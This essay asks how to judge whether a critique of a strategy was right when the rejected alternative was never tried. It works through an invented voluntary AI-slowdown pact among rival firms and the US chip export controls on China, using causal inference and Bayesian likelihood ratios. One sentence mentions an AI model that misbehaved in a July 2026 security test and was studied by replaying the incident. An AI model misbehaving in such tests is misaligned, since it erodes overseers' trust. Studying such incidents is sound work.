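# Judging whether a critique of an AI strategy was right when the alternative was never tried

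## What would make a critique of a strategy right?

A strategy critique is a claim that a named flaw will make a plan fail, or make it do worse than an alternative that was available at the time. Anyone can offer one, including a dissenting employee or a newspaper columnist, and some organisations appoint a red team to critique their strategy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as a team whose job is to subject an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge". Its members look for flaws in the logic, stress-test the plan and suggest other options. In the AI industry, "red teaming" more often means attacking a model or a computer system to see how it breaks than challenging a plan.

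Critics usually examine a strategy before anyone implements it. Modern Civil Service (2023), a British government blog, describes defence officials testing strategies this way with red teams and wargames. Once a plan has gone ahead, people want to know whether its critics were right, but by then nobody can try the alternative. The handbook's opening chapter, for example, cites the Chilcot Inquiry, the official British investigation of the Iraq war, which found the planning "wholly inadequate". The chapter then asserts that red teaming could well have led to better analysis and a better outcome. That is plausible, but no inquiry can check it, because there is no record of how the war would have gone with better analysis.

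### The pact example

Suppose several rival AI firms draft a pact not to train any system above a set level of capability for two years. Before signing, they ask a red team to look for flaws. The red team reports that the pact has no penalty for leaving. It argues that no firm gains much by leaving while they are level, but that once one firm leads, it can make its lead permanent by racing on, the others will follow, and the pact will collapse. The red team recommends a binding law with penalties instead, but the firms sign the pact anyway. One could dispute the argument, since a leader might welcome a freeze that keeps it in front, but the red team has clearly stated a flaw, a prediction and an alternative.

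The example is invented, but it resembles the events of autumn 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that commercial incentives discouraged them from doing so. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed that development should slow, and listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. One part of Amodei's plan would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, an arrangement he compared to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

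At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes steps that include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Unlike the invented pact, the accord does not include a slowdown, but it raised the same worry. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that the one-page text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The text also acknowledges that legislators might later turn its steps into law. Companies and governments do face this choice between a promise and a statute, and they will try only one at a time.

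### Five things "right" can mean

Back in the invented case, fourteen months pass. One firm has pulled well ahead and the pact has collapsed. The members of the red team say that they were right. They could mean any of these:

1. The flaw existed. Nothing in the pact made leaving costly for a firm in the lead.
2. The predicted event occurred. One firm took the lead, and the pact then collapsed.
3. The flaw caused the bad outcome. Had the pact included a penalty, it would have held.
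4. The recommended alternative would have done better. A binding law would have kept the slowdown going for longer, or at a lower cost.
5. The critique was well reasoned, given what the red team could have known when it wrote.

In ordinary argument, people treat one of these as if it established another, usually inferring all the rest from the event. Small changes to the story show that one can hold without another.

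Suppose one firm takes the lead but stays in the pact because its chief executive has staked her reputation on it. The flaw was there all along, but the predicted collapse never came. Now suppose instead that the firms had signed a confidential side letter, with ruinous damages for any firm that left. Leaving would be costly, so the flaw would not exist. The prediction could still come true if one firm pulled ahead and a court struck down the pact as a breach of competition law just when the red team expected it to collapse.

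In another version of the case, there is no side letter, so the flaw is real again, and a foreign developer outside the pact releases a much stronger system. The government that would have had to enforce any penalty urges the firms to catch up, and all of them quit the pact within a week, whether they were ahead or behind. The flaw came before the collapse but did not cause it. This is the version that would fool most people, because everything the red team wrote down in advance has happened.

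A red team can also be right about the damage a flaw will do and still give bad advice. Suppose the leader leaves the pact because nothing stops it, as its internal emails show, and a penalty would have kept it in. The law the red team wanted would have spent three years in the legislature, with no restraint on anyone in the meantime, so the pact's fourteen months of slowdown were better than none. The advice can also be good when the flaw the red team identified did not cause the collapse. If a court voids the pact because competition law forbids private agreements of this kind, a statute might well have survived. The red team then recommended the better plan, but for a reason unrelated to the collapse.

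Whether a critique was right is separate from whether it was well reasoned. A red team that read every document it had access to, found no penalty and drew the obvious conclusion reasoned well, even if a secret side letter made the conclusion false. If another team predicted the collapse because its members disliked one of the chief executives, it reasoned badly whether or not the collapse happened.

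The five claims are not fully independent. A flaw must exist to cause anything, so the claim about cause implies the claim about existence. It does not imply the prediction, though. The leader might stay in the pact on paper while training its new system in secret. The missing penalty would then have ruined the slowdown, even though the predicted collapse of the pact never happened.

### The outcome nobody sees

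A counterfactual is what would have happened if some specified thing had been different. Statisticians handle counterfactuals by listing each case's potential outcomes, which are the results it would have under each possible choice. The terms overlap but differ because, as *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) explains, all the potential outcomes have the same status until someone makes the choice, and only then does one of them become contrary to fact. The pact has two potential outcomes.

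| Choice | Is the slowdown in force after two years? |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pact (the firms signed it) | No. It collapsed after fourteen months. |
| Binding law (no legislature passed it) | Unknown |

A plan scores 1 if the slowdown is still in force after two years and 0 if it is not. Before the firms choose, there are four possibilities, with the pact's score written first. Both plans might hold (1, 1), only the pact (1, 0), only the law (0, 1), or neither (0, 0). The collapse of the pact rules out the first two. It leaves (0, 1), where the law would have saved the slowdown, and (0, 0), where neither plan would have. The effect of choosing the pact rather than the law is the pact's score minus the law's, which is −1 in the (0, 1) case and 0 in the (0, 0) case. At least by this measure, the red team's advice was valuable in the (0, 1) case and made no difference in the (0, 0) case, but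 the collapse looks the same in both.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same case, so "it is impossible to observe the effect of *t* on *u*", where *t* is the choice and *u* the case. The emphasis is on "observe", because Holland thought causal knowledge was still possible. Someone who flicks a light switch reasonably believes that the switch turned on the light. That belief assumes that the light does not go on and off by itself and that earlier flicks do not affect later ones. These assumptions are excellent for a lamp but poor for the pact, because firms that have watched one agreement fail will approach the next differently, and the technology will have changed too.

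Holland's other way around the problem is to estimate an average effect over many cases instead of the effect in one. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) sets out a condition that statisticians call "no interference", which requires that each unit's outcome depend only on the treatment that unit receives. Individual AI firms fail this condition, since whether one firm slows down depends heavily on what its rivals do. The natural unit is the whole industry over the life of the pact, which leaves only one case. Holland also warned that even where an average exists, it may be irrelevant to the one unit a person cares about if effects vary a great deal between units.

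Two of the five claims, that the flaw caused the collapse and that the alternative would have done better, each depend on a different outcome that nobody sees. For Holland, an effect is always relative to another cause, so we first need to ask what the pact is being compared with. The claim about the alternative compares it with a law, whose outcome is missing from the bottom row of the table. The claim about cause compares it with the same pact without the flaw, which would need a third row, also empty. A critic can therefore be right that the flaw caused the collapse but wrong that a law would have done better.

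That third row is also hard to define. "The same pact minus its flaw" might mean a pact with a small fine, with a fine large enough to bankrupt a firm, or with inspectors. The pact might survive in one of these versions and collapse in another, and evidence alone may not be enough to choose between them. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) gives the example of governments that sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. Because smokers die earlier, less smoking might have cost the health services more, so the companies could argue that they had saved the public money. Courts usually refused to hear this argument. They compared the actual world with one in which people lived equally long but in better health. The paper treats the choice of comparison as a decision of policy as much as of science.

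The comparison does not work for some "flaws". Holland held that something can count as a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. A missing penalty qualifies, since the drafters could have included one. Rivalry between the firms may not, because firms that did not compete would be different firms, and an agreement among them would be a different plan. A critic who names such a flaw has said something true and perhaps important, but it is unclear what it would mean for the flaw to have caused the collapse.

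The other three claims can be checked without knowing what would have happened in other circumstances. Someone can check whether the flaw existed by reading the agreement and any side letters, whether the predicted event occurred by watching for it, and whether the reasoning was sound by comparing the critique with the information available when the red team wrote it. Any of these checks may be difficult in practice, especially if the documents are secret, but the evidence could in principle be obtained. The flaw can be checked by reading only if it is a fact about the text, such as "The pact has no penalty." A claim such as "The pact is such that any leader would abandon it" is about what would happen, and if no firm ever takes the lead, nobody will see whether it was true.

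### Effects of causes and causes of effects

A red team, writing before the event, answers a different question from its judges, who write afterwards. Dawid and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. When Ann has a headache and wonders whether an aspirin would clear it within half an hour, she is asking about the effects of causes, or what follows from a given action. If she takes the aspirin, the headache goes, and she wonders whether the aspirin cleared it, she is asking about the causes of effects, or what produced a given result.

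The same trial can show whether to take a drug without showing whether the drug caused a particular recovery. Suppose that 30% of headaches clear within half an hour with aspirin, and 12% without. Ann should take the aspirin. But once she has taken it and recovered, she can't find out whether she would have recovered anyway, as some people do. Dawid and colleagues define a probability of causation for such cases, but even ideal trial data generally narrow it only to a range.

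In the pact example, the red team's report is mostly about the effects of causes. It holds that agreements without penalties tend to break once one party leads, and the history of other agreements bears on that. The verdict that people want after the collapse, that the missing penalty broke this one, concerns the cause of an effect. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, divide the ground more finely, into four questions, and each has a version for the pact:

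- Forecasting: the firms have signed. Is the pact likely to collapse?
- Backcasting: the pact has collapsed. Had the firms signed a secret side letter?
- Decision: the firms have not yet signed. Should they choose the pact or press for the law?
- Attribution: the firms signed without a penalty, and the pact collapsed. Did it collapse because of that?

Attribution differs from the other three, which depend on events that are still unknown and to which people can assign probabilities. In attribution, both events are known, but the link between them is uncertain. The claim that the law would have done better also changes over time. Before the signing, it is part of the decision, and two forecasts are enough to assess it, one for each plan. After the collapse, it is about what this industry would have done in these particular years. The old forecast for the law may still be the best guide to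 that, but nobody can now check it.

Courts have had to separate general causal claims from particular ones. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. As Dawid and Musio recount, the women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found the general claim unproven at the three lower doses and left it open at the highest. In the two cases chosen for close study, it found that the women could not establish that the drug had caused their diabetes. A critic of the pact could similarly have a respectable general case against agreements without penalties but no way to show that the lack of a penalty caused this one to fail.

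Gelman (2010), in *Causality and Statistical Learning*, observes that questions about why something happened are often more interesting and motivate much of social science, while questions about what an action will do are easier to answer. Another of Holland's reasons for starting with the effects of causes was that the cause assigned to a given effect can always be revised. Researchers might first name bacteria as the cause of a disease, then the toxins the bacteria produce, and then certain chemical reactions. Explanations of the pact's collapse could be revised in the same way. We could say the leader left because nothing stopped it, because its investors were restless, or because a stock offering was due in the spring, and each of these could be true. The effect of choosing the pact rather than the law has the same definition whichever explanation we give, even though nobody can observe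 that effect.

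## Why does history not show what the alternative would have done?

People judging the pact could manage without the missing row of the table if history supplied a fair substitute, such as a second run of the same years or a matching industry that got its binding law. It seldom does, and several obstacles usually stand in the way at once:

- Events run once, and nobody can reset them.
- Chance affects the result, and early accidents shape what comes later.
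- Other actors and trends push on the same result while the plan is in force.
- The people involved watch the plan and react to it, so no untouched group remains for comparison.
- Governments and firms carry out something other than the plan the critic attacked, and either side can then claim that nobody tried its idea.

### One run, and the luck in it

Nobody can rerun an industry's history from the day of the signing with one clause changed. An AI model's behaviour is unusual in that researchers can rerun it. After a model misbehaved in a security test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute replayed the incident with one condition changed (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

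Without reruns, it is hard to tell how much of a result was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured this for pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by building an online music market and running it several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The site randomly assigned each newcomer either to an independent group, whose members saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds", whose members also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random positions. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and people in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded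 songs at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

The researchers measured quality by the independent group's downloads, which showed what this audience liked when nobody influenced it. If quality alone decided success, all eight worlds should have produced nearly the same chart. To test this, they averaged the difference in each song's share of downloads over every pair of worlds, then compared it with the difference between two random parts of the independent group. The worlds differed by more than the two parts did, and by more still in the second experiment. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Chart position was hardest to predict for songs of middling quality.

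An analyst who saw only one of those worlds would see a clear winner and listeners who agreed on it. She would look for whatever made the song win, perhaps its chorus. If a talent scout had turned the band down, she would conclude that the scout had poor judgment. In another world the same song might sit halfway down the chart, and the scout would look shrewd. The mistake is easy to make because the influence that makes success hard to predict also makes it look obvious afterwards. Salganik and colleagues point out that the more people know about one another's choices, the more they seem to share the same tastes.

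Luck did not decide everything in the experiment, because quality kept the best songs away from the bottom, and a bad enough plan may likewise fail in nearly every run. But luck could well play a larger part in the pact, which depends on a handful of executives, any one of whom might fall ill or lose a boardroom vote, while a song chart adds up thousands of small choices. Both cases involve feedback. Each firm's decision to stay depends on what it sees the others doing, so one ambiguous product launch in the third month could start a rush to leave that would not otherwise have happened. This is path dependence, in which an early accident changes the odds of everything after it. We can't tell from a single run whether a collapse after fourteen months is the usual outcome of such a pact or a rare one.

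### Chip export controls on China

The other obstacles are easier to see in a real dispute. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In September 2022, the month before the Biden administration greatly widened these controls, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) argued that limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American firms and might do little to stop Chinese firms from innovating, so the United States should concentrate on advancing its own technology. Like the red team's report on the pact, it identifies a flaw, makes a prediction and proposes an alternative.

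A bolder version of the critique is that the controls speed up the industry Washington wants to hold back, because they give Chinese firms a reason to stop buying foreign technology. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called this the critics' most important argument.

By 2026, both sides could cite figures. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors* (2026) that Chinese-made machines held 10–15% of China's market for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened. The share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above Beijing's target of 30%. They conclude that the controls "clearly accelerated" a long-standing drive for self-reliance.

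On the other side, *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) compared the published plans of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and Huawei, its main Chinese rival. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and under those plans would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. McGuire then assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Huawei would still produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

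These numbers hardly conflict, because they describe different industries, one that makes chipmaking machines and one that makes chips. Each side also has to imagine a China without controls. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) supposes that China would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the most advanced tool for printing circuits on silicon, in 2019. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, would then have bought many more and become second only to Taiwan's TSMC in advanced chips. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) supposes that Chinese chip factories would still have been reluctant to rely on inferior Chinese machines.

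Without the export controls, China could have made far more advanced chips than it does now, using imported machines, and its own toolmakers could have been weaker. The controls would then have sped up the toolmakers and slowed down the chipmakers. Whether the critics were right would depend on which industry they meant, and on how long one is willing to wait for better machines to lead to better chips.

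Market shares can also mislead here, because the domestic share rises when foreign sales fall. Shivakumar and colleagues cite a projection that Chinese firms will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Nvidia alone held 90% of the market for AI computing power before the controls. A change that large does not require any growth in Chinese production. If foreign firms sell 90 chips and domestic firms sell 10, and controls then cut foreign sales to 10, the domestic share rises from 10% to 50% even if domestic output stays the same.

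### What else pushed on the result

China wanted to make its own chips before the controls existed. Allen traces this ambition to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency and a 2015 roadmap that set targets and deadlines for each kind of machine. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. The ambition is a confounder, meaning something that influences both the choice and the outcome. It gave Washington a reason to restrict Chinese firms, and it also helped those firms grow. Allen found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, slowing slightly after 2021. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the controls set off a boom, although Allen wrote before the domestic share of the equipment market jumped to 35%.

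The critics can reasonably reply that planners in Beijing had always wanted domestic machines, and that the factories' reluctance to use them held back sales. Shivakumar and colleagues note that state support began in 2014, yet customers still bought little through 2021. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, Chinese toolmakers got into the leading factories because of the October 2022 controls. I find no settled answer in the spending data, which cover what toolmakers invested but not why customers bought.

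Beijing also reportedly requires chipmakers to buy at least half of their new equipment at home. In *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, van Gerven (2026) lists this rule among the causes of the rise. A defender of the controls can treat the rule as a separate cause, but a critic will reply that Beijing imposed it because of the controls. If so, the rule's effect is part of the controls' effect and should not be subtracted from it. Who is right depends on whether Beijing would have imposed the rule without the controls, which is another counterfactual.

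Stockpiling makes the timing of the rise in the domestic share harder to interpret. Chinese factories bought foreign machines early, before the next round of rules could stop them, and in July 2024 the head of ASML, the Dutch lithography firm, told investors that these customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought. Such buying temporarily lowers the domestic share, so some of the jump from 25% to 35% may simply reflect the end of the stockpiling.

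Smuggling makes both sides' evidence harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Huawei also used a shell company to obtain chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to AI Frontiers, and McGuire puts the total at nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits. Some apparent Chinese progress in chipmaking may therefore reflect chips made by TSMC.

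The policy also kept changing. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists new rounds of restrictions in October 2023, December 2024 and March 2025. In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the restrictions by approving sales of Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best chip it had previously allowed. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries, as Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. Anyone who compares outcomes before and after the policy has to choose which of these dates to use.

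Judging the controls by the performance of China's AI models is harder because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. In July 2026 this measure seemed to favor the critics. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in performance, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) credited greater efficiency for the progress and reported that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. By late November the outlook had reversed. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might drop as much as nine months behind, and blamed both the controls and a crackdown on this kind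 of copying. A verdict based on models would have changed within five months, and it would not have isolated the effect of the controls on either date.

### Nobody stood still

No comparison group exists to show what would have happened without the US controls. Even the years before the controls already contain part of their effect. In 2019 YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker, began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. The campaign occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers, although no significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time. Allen attributes it to fear of future controls, after Washington had restricted sales to the telecoms company ZTE in 2018.

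Chinese industries that faced no controls offer another comparison. The solar cell and electric car industries both grew very fast, which suggests that Chinese industries do not need a foreign embargo to grow quickly. Allen treats this comparison cautiously because chipmaking machines are much harder to build than solar panels, and warns against using anecdotes to decide "what the counterfactual outcome would have been". The industries also overlap, since Naura makes equipment for both solar cells and chips and can use money and experience from one business in the other.

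Chip industries in other countries can't show how China's would have developed without the export controls, because the controls changed them too. The advanced machines that China could not buy went to factories in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. American toolmakers also began supplying China from abroad. Their sales to China were 1.6 times the value of such machines shipped there from the United States in 2021, and 3.1 times by 2024.

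People can react to a prediction as well as to a policy. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to the music experiment, researchers showed 12,207 participants inverted popularity rankings. For most of the songs, the false popularity became real. A leaked red-team report could similarly help break up the pact if each firm read that the others were likely to leave and decided to leave first. The collapse would then match the prediction partly because the red team had made it. This is less of a worry with export controls, since Beijing would have known that it depended on foreign machines without American commentators pointing it out.

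### The plan that nobody carried out

Betts (2000), in *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, examined ten arguments that strategy cannot work in war and concluded that the prospects of successfully implementing any particular strategy are weak at best. If so, critics and defenders will often be arguing about a plan that was never carried out as written.

Supporters of strict controls can say that Washington never tried them. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, point out that China could still buy and upgrade older lithography machines. They expect its several hundred such machines to be able to print millions of high-end chips in 2026. Enforcement was also weak. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access among the ways around the rules (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia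 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Those who wanted narrow controls, like those who wanted broader ones, can argue that their policy was never tried. Washington described its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the policy has grown to cover large parts of the chip and computing industries.

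Such complaints are sometimes true, and Allen's version is specific enough to be useful. Allen argues that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, including more Chinese investment in domestic technology, but few of the benefits. This partly supports the critics, because no controls might have been better if Washington was only ever likely to manage half measures. A critic who said in 2022 that the government would fail to enforce the rules can fairly count the leaks as part of the prediction. But China did not face strict controls, so a critic who said only that strict controls would backfire can't count them.

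### What would separate the two readings

The most outspoken people in the dispute have a stake in it. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. Nvidia wants to sell chips in that market. *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China's massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026) reports a similar claim from Xu Zhijun, Huawei's chairman, that American restrictions unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry. Both men may be right, but they would have reason to make these claims even if the claims were false.

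Better evidence would begin with an agreed measure. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* attributes analysts' swings between praising and vilifying the controls to the lack of one. Even a simple quantity such as China's total computing power is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts only chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones, and estimates China's share at just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips.

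Several kinds of data would help to tell the readings apart:

- **Domestic machines by type of production line.** Shivakumar and colleagues think the recent gains probably come from lines that make older kinds of chip, for which foreign machines have largely remained on sale. If so, the ban itself did not force the switch, though fear of a future ban may have.
- **Factories' purchasing records.** These could show whether a factory chose a Chinese machine because it could not get a foreign one, because Beijing told it to, or because the Chinese machine was cheaper.
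- **The origin of the silicon in Huawei's chips.** Engineers can take chips apart to find out who made them. If most of the dies came from TSMC, Huawei's output in those years is evidence of evasion and says little about Chinese factories.
- **The computing power behind each leading Chinese model.** A breakdown into domestic, smuggled and rented chips would show whether the labs had got around the controls or learned to do without the chips.

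Much of this information exists, but outsiders are unlikely to see it soon. According to *Innovation under Pressure*, China's semiconductor industry association advised its members in 2024 to be careful when talking to foreigners about the industry. The commerce ministry later blacklisted the research firm TechInsights for reporting that TSMC had made chips designed by Huawei.

The approval of H200 sales does not show what Chinese firms would have done without the controls, because China has already lost its supply once and will behave differently as a result. Even if the controls drove the firms to Chinese chips, lifting them may not bring the firms back to Nvidia. Shivakumar and colleagues report that Beijing has encouraged firms to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and is said to be planning a cap on imports. A critic of the controls can take this as proof that they did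 lasting damage, and a defender can take it as proof that Beijing was always going to shut American chips out. Bargaining is a third possible explanation, since McGuire considers China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip a negotiating tactic.

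## How much does a single success or failure reveal about the flaw?

When both sides of a dispute can cite the same event as proof, the event is usually weak evidence for either. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1, so even a dramatic one should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

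The pact clearly has no penalty, but it is uncertain whether that matters. Here, "the flaw is real" means that the missing penalty makes the pact more likely to collapse. Suppose the probability of collapse within two years is 0.7 if the flaw is real and still 0.5 if it is not, because a court or a foreign rival could also end the pact. Suppose also that a neutral observer starts out 50% confident that the flaw is real.

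### One collapse, one success

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing that confidence. In the ratio form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) sets out, the odds after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the pact collapses, the steps are:

1. Odds before: 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.
2. Likelihood ratio of a collapse: 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4.
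3. Odds after: 1 × 1.4 = 1.4.
4. Odds turned back into a probability: 1.4 ÷ (1 + 1.4) = 0.583, or about 58%.

If the pact holds, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The odds fall to 0.6, and the probability to 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 37.5%.

Counting cases gives the same answers. If 200 industries have such a pact and the flaw is real in 100 of them, about 70 of those 100 pacts collapse, as do 50 of the other 100. The flaw is real in 70 of the 120 pacts that collapse, or 58%, and in 30 of the 80 that hold, or 37.5%.

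A move from 50% to 58% is close to the smallest that people notice. Alan Turing weighed evidence in wartime codebreaking in decibans, and the number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, put the smallest change that human intuition can perceive at about a deciban or half a deciban. One collapse of the pact is worth 1.5 decibans, and getting from 50% to 95% takes 12.8, so even if every pact collapsed, the observer would need to see nine collapses.

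### How many cases would be enough?

A real run of cases would include some successes, and these pull the other way. Logarithms make the total easy to follow, because likelihood ratios multiply across independent cases and their logarithms simply add. In natural logarithms, each collapse adds ln 1.4 = 0.336 and each success subtracts 0.511. If the flaw is real, 70% of the pacts collapse, so the average gain per case is:

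0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 = 2.94. Dividing 2.94 by 0.082 gives about 36 cases. The division relies on Wald's lemma, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* uses to find how many cases, on average, an investigator must collect one at a time before the evidence reaches a set level. The true average is slightly higher because the last case usually takes the total a little past that level.

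If the flaw is real, there is still about a 9% chance that even 36 pacts will produce so few collapses that the whole record is evidence against the flaw. Turing met the same difficulty in codebreaking, where, as Good recalls, the variance of the evidence was "disconcertingly large".

There will not be 36 cases in AI strategy, because 36 consecutive two-year pacts would take 72 years. The formula for the average number of cases also assumes that the cases are independent and alike, which successive pacts among the same few firms would not be.

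### Predictions that could easily have been wrong

One case can still be strong evidence if the critic predicted something that would be surprising unless the critic were right. A vague forecast about the pact, such as "This will end badly," is weak evidence even when it comes true. Almost anything could count as a bad ending, including a pact that holds but costs too much, so the forecast might have a 95% chance of coming true if the flaw is real and a 90% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, and a correct forecast raises an observer's confidence that the flaw is real from 50% to 51%.

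The other critic says that the pact will break within six months of one firm taking the lead, and that this firm will break it. That is one particular kind of collapse, so the earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 have to be divided between it and all the other kinds. One plausible division is this:

| What happens within two years | Probability if the flaw is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
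|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader breaks the pact within six months of taking the lead | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
| The pact collapses in some other way | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 40% |
| The pact holds | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 37.5% |

If one firm pulled ahead in month ten and walked out in month fourteen, the observer should be 89% confident that the flaw is real, though the flaw may not have caused this particular collapse. But if every firm quit at once because a foreign developer had released a stronger system, confidence should fall to 40%, even though the plan failed as the critic predicted. People who record only "success" or "failure" would treat both collapses the same way and raise their confidence to 58% in each case.

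If the flaw is real, the average gain per case rises from 0.082 to 0.557, so five or six cases would provide as much information as 36 at the lower rate. This is an instance of a general theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that dividing the possible outcomes more finely increases the information an investigator can expect, provided the new categories have different likelihood ratios.

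The psychologist Paul Meehl used the weather to show that a correct prediction counts for more when it is more precise. As *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* retells it, a theory that correctly predicts rain sometime in April will impress nobody. Scientists will be more impressed if it picks out the five days on which rain falls, and will take it very seriously if it also gives the amount in millimetres. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a set of notes on Meehl's paper, quotes the maxim behind the example, that we should not attribute orderliness to "a damn strange coincidence".

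A detailed prediction supports the critique only if the critic's reasoning makes the detail probable and the rival explanations make it improbable. "The pact will break on a Tuesday" is specific and unlikely to come true, but a missing penalty makes Tuesday no likelier than any other day. If the pact does break on a Tuesday, the day adds nothing to the case for the flaw. The critic must also write the prediction down beforehand, since anyone can find a striking detail in a collapse that has already happened.

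A critic who makes a forecast of this kind risks being shown wrong. Karl Popper admired the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, because a failure to find the effect would have refuted the theory. *Heads I win, tails you lose?* (2015) quotes Popper contrasting it with psychological theories for which practically any human behaviour could count as confirmation. "This will end badly" has the same weakness. A critic who is nearly certain of collapse also takes a risk. If the pact has a 99% chance of collapse with the flaw and a 50% chance without it, a pact that holds through a real test cuts an observer's confidence that the flaw exists from 50% to about 2%.

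### What if the probabilities are invented?

A defender of the pact could reasonably reject all of these numbers, since nobody has figures on how often agreements between AI firms collapse. Several conclusions hold anyway, because they depend little or not at all on the size of the numbers.

As long as a collapse is more probable with the flaw than without it, a collapse raises confidence that the flaw exists and a success lowers it, whatever the exact probabilities.

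There is also a limit to how much a bare failure can show. Because no probability exceeds 1, the likelihood ratio of a failure can't be more than 1 divided by the probability of failure without the flaw. If plans like the pact fail half the time without the flaw, one failure can at most double the odds that the flaw was real, which takes an observer from 50% to 67%. For one failure to take the observer from 50% to 95%, the plan could have had no more than about a 5% chance of failing without the flaw. Some plans are that safe, but a voluntary agreement between fierce competitors is not obviously one of them. I think this limit is the most useful result of the exercise, because a defender and a critic can apply it after agreeing only on a rough probability of failure without the flaw.

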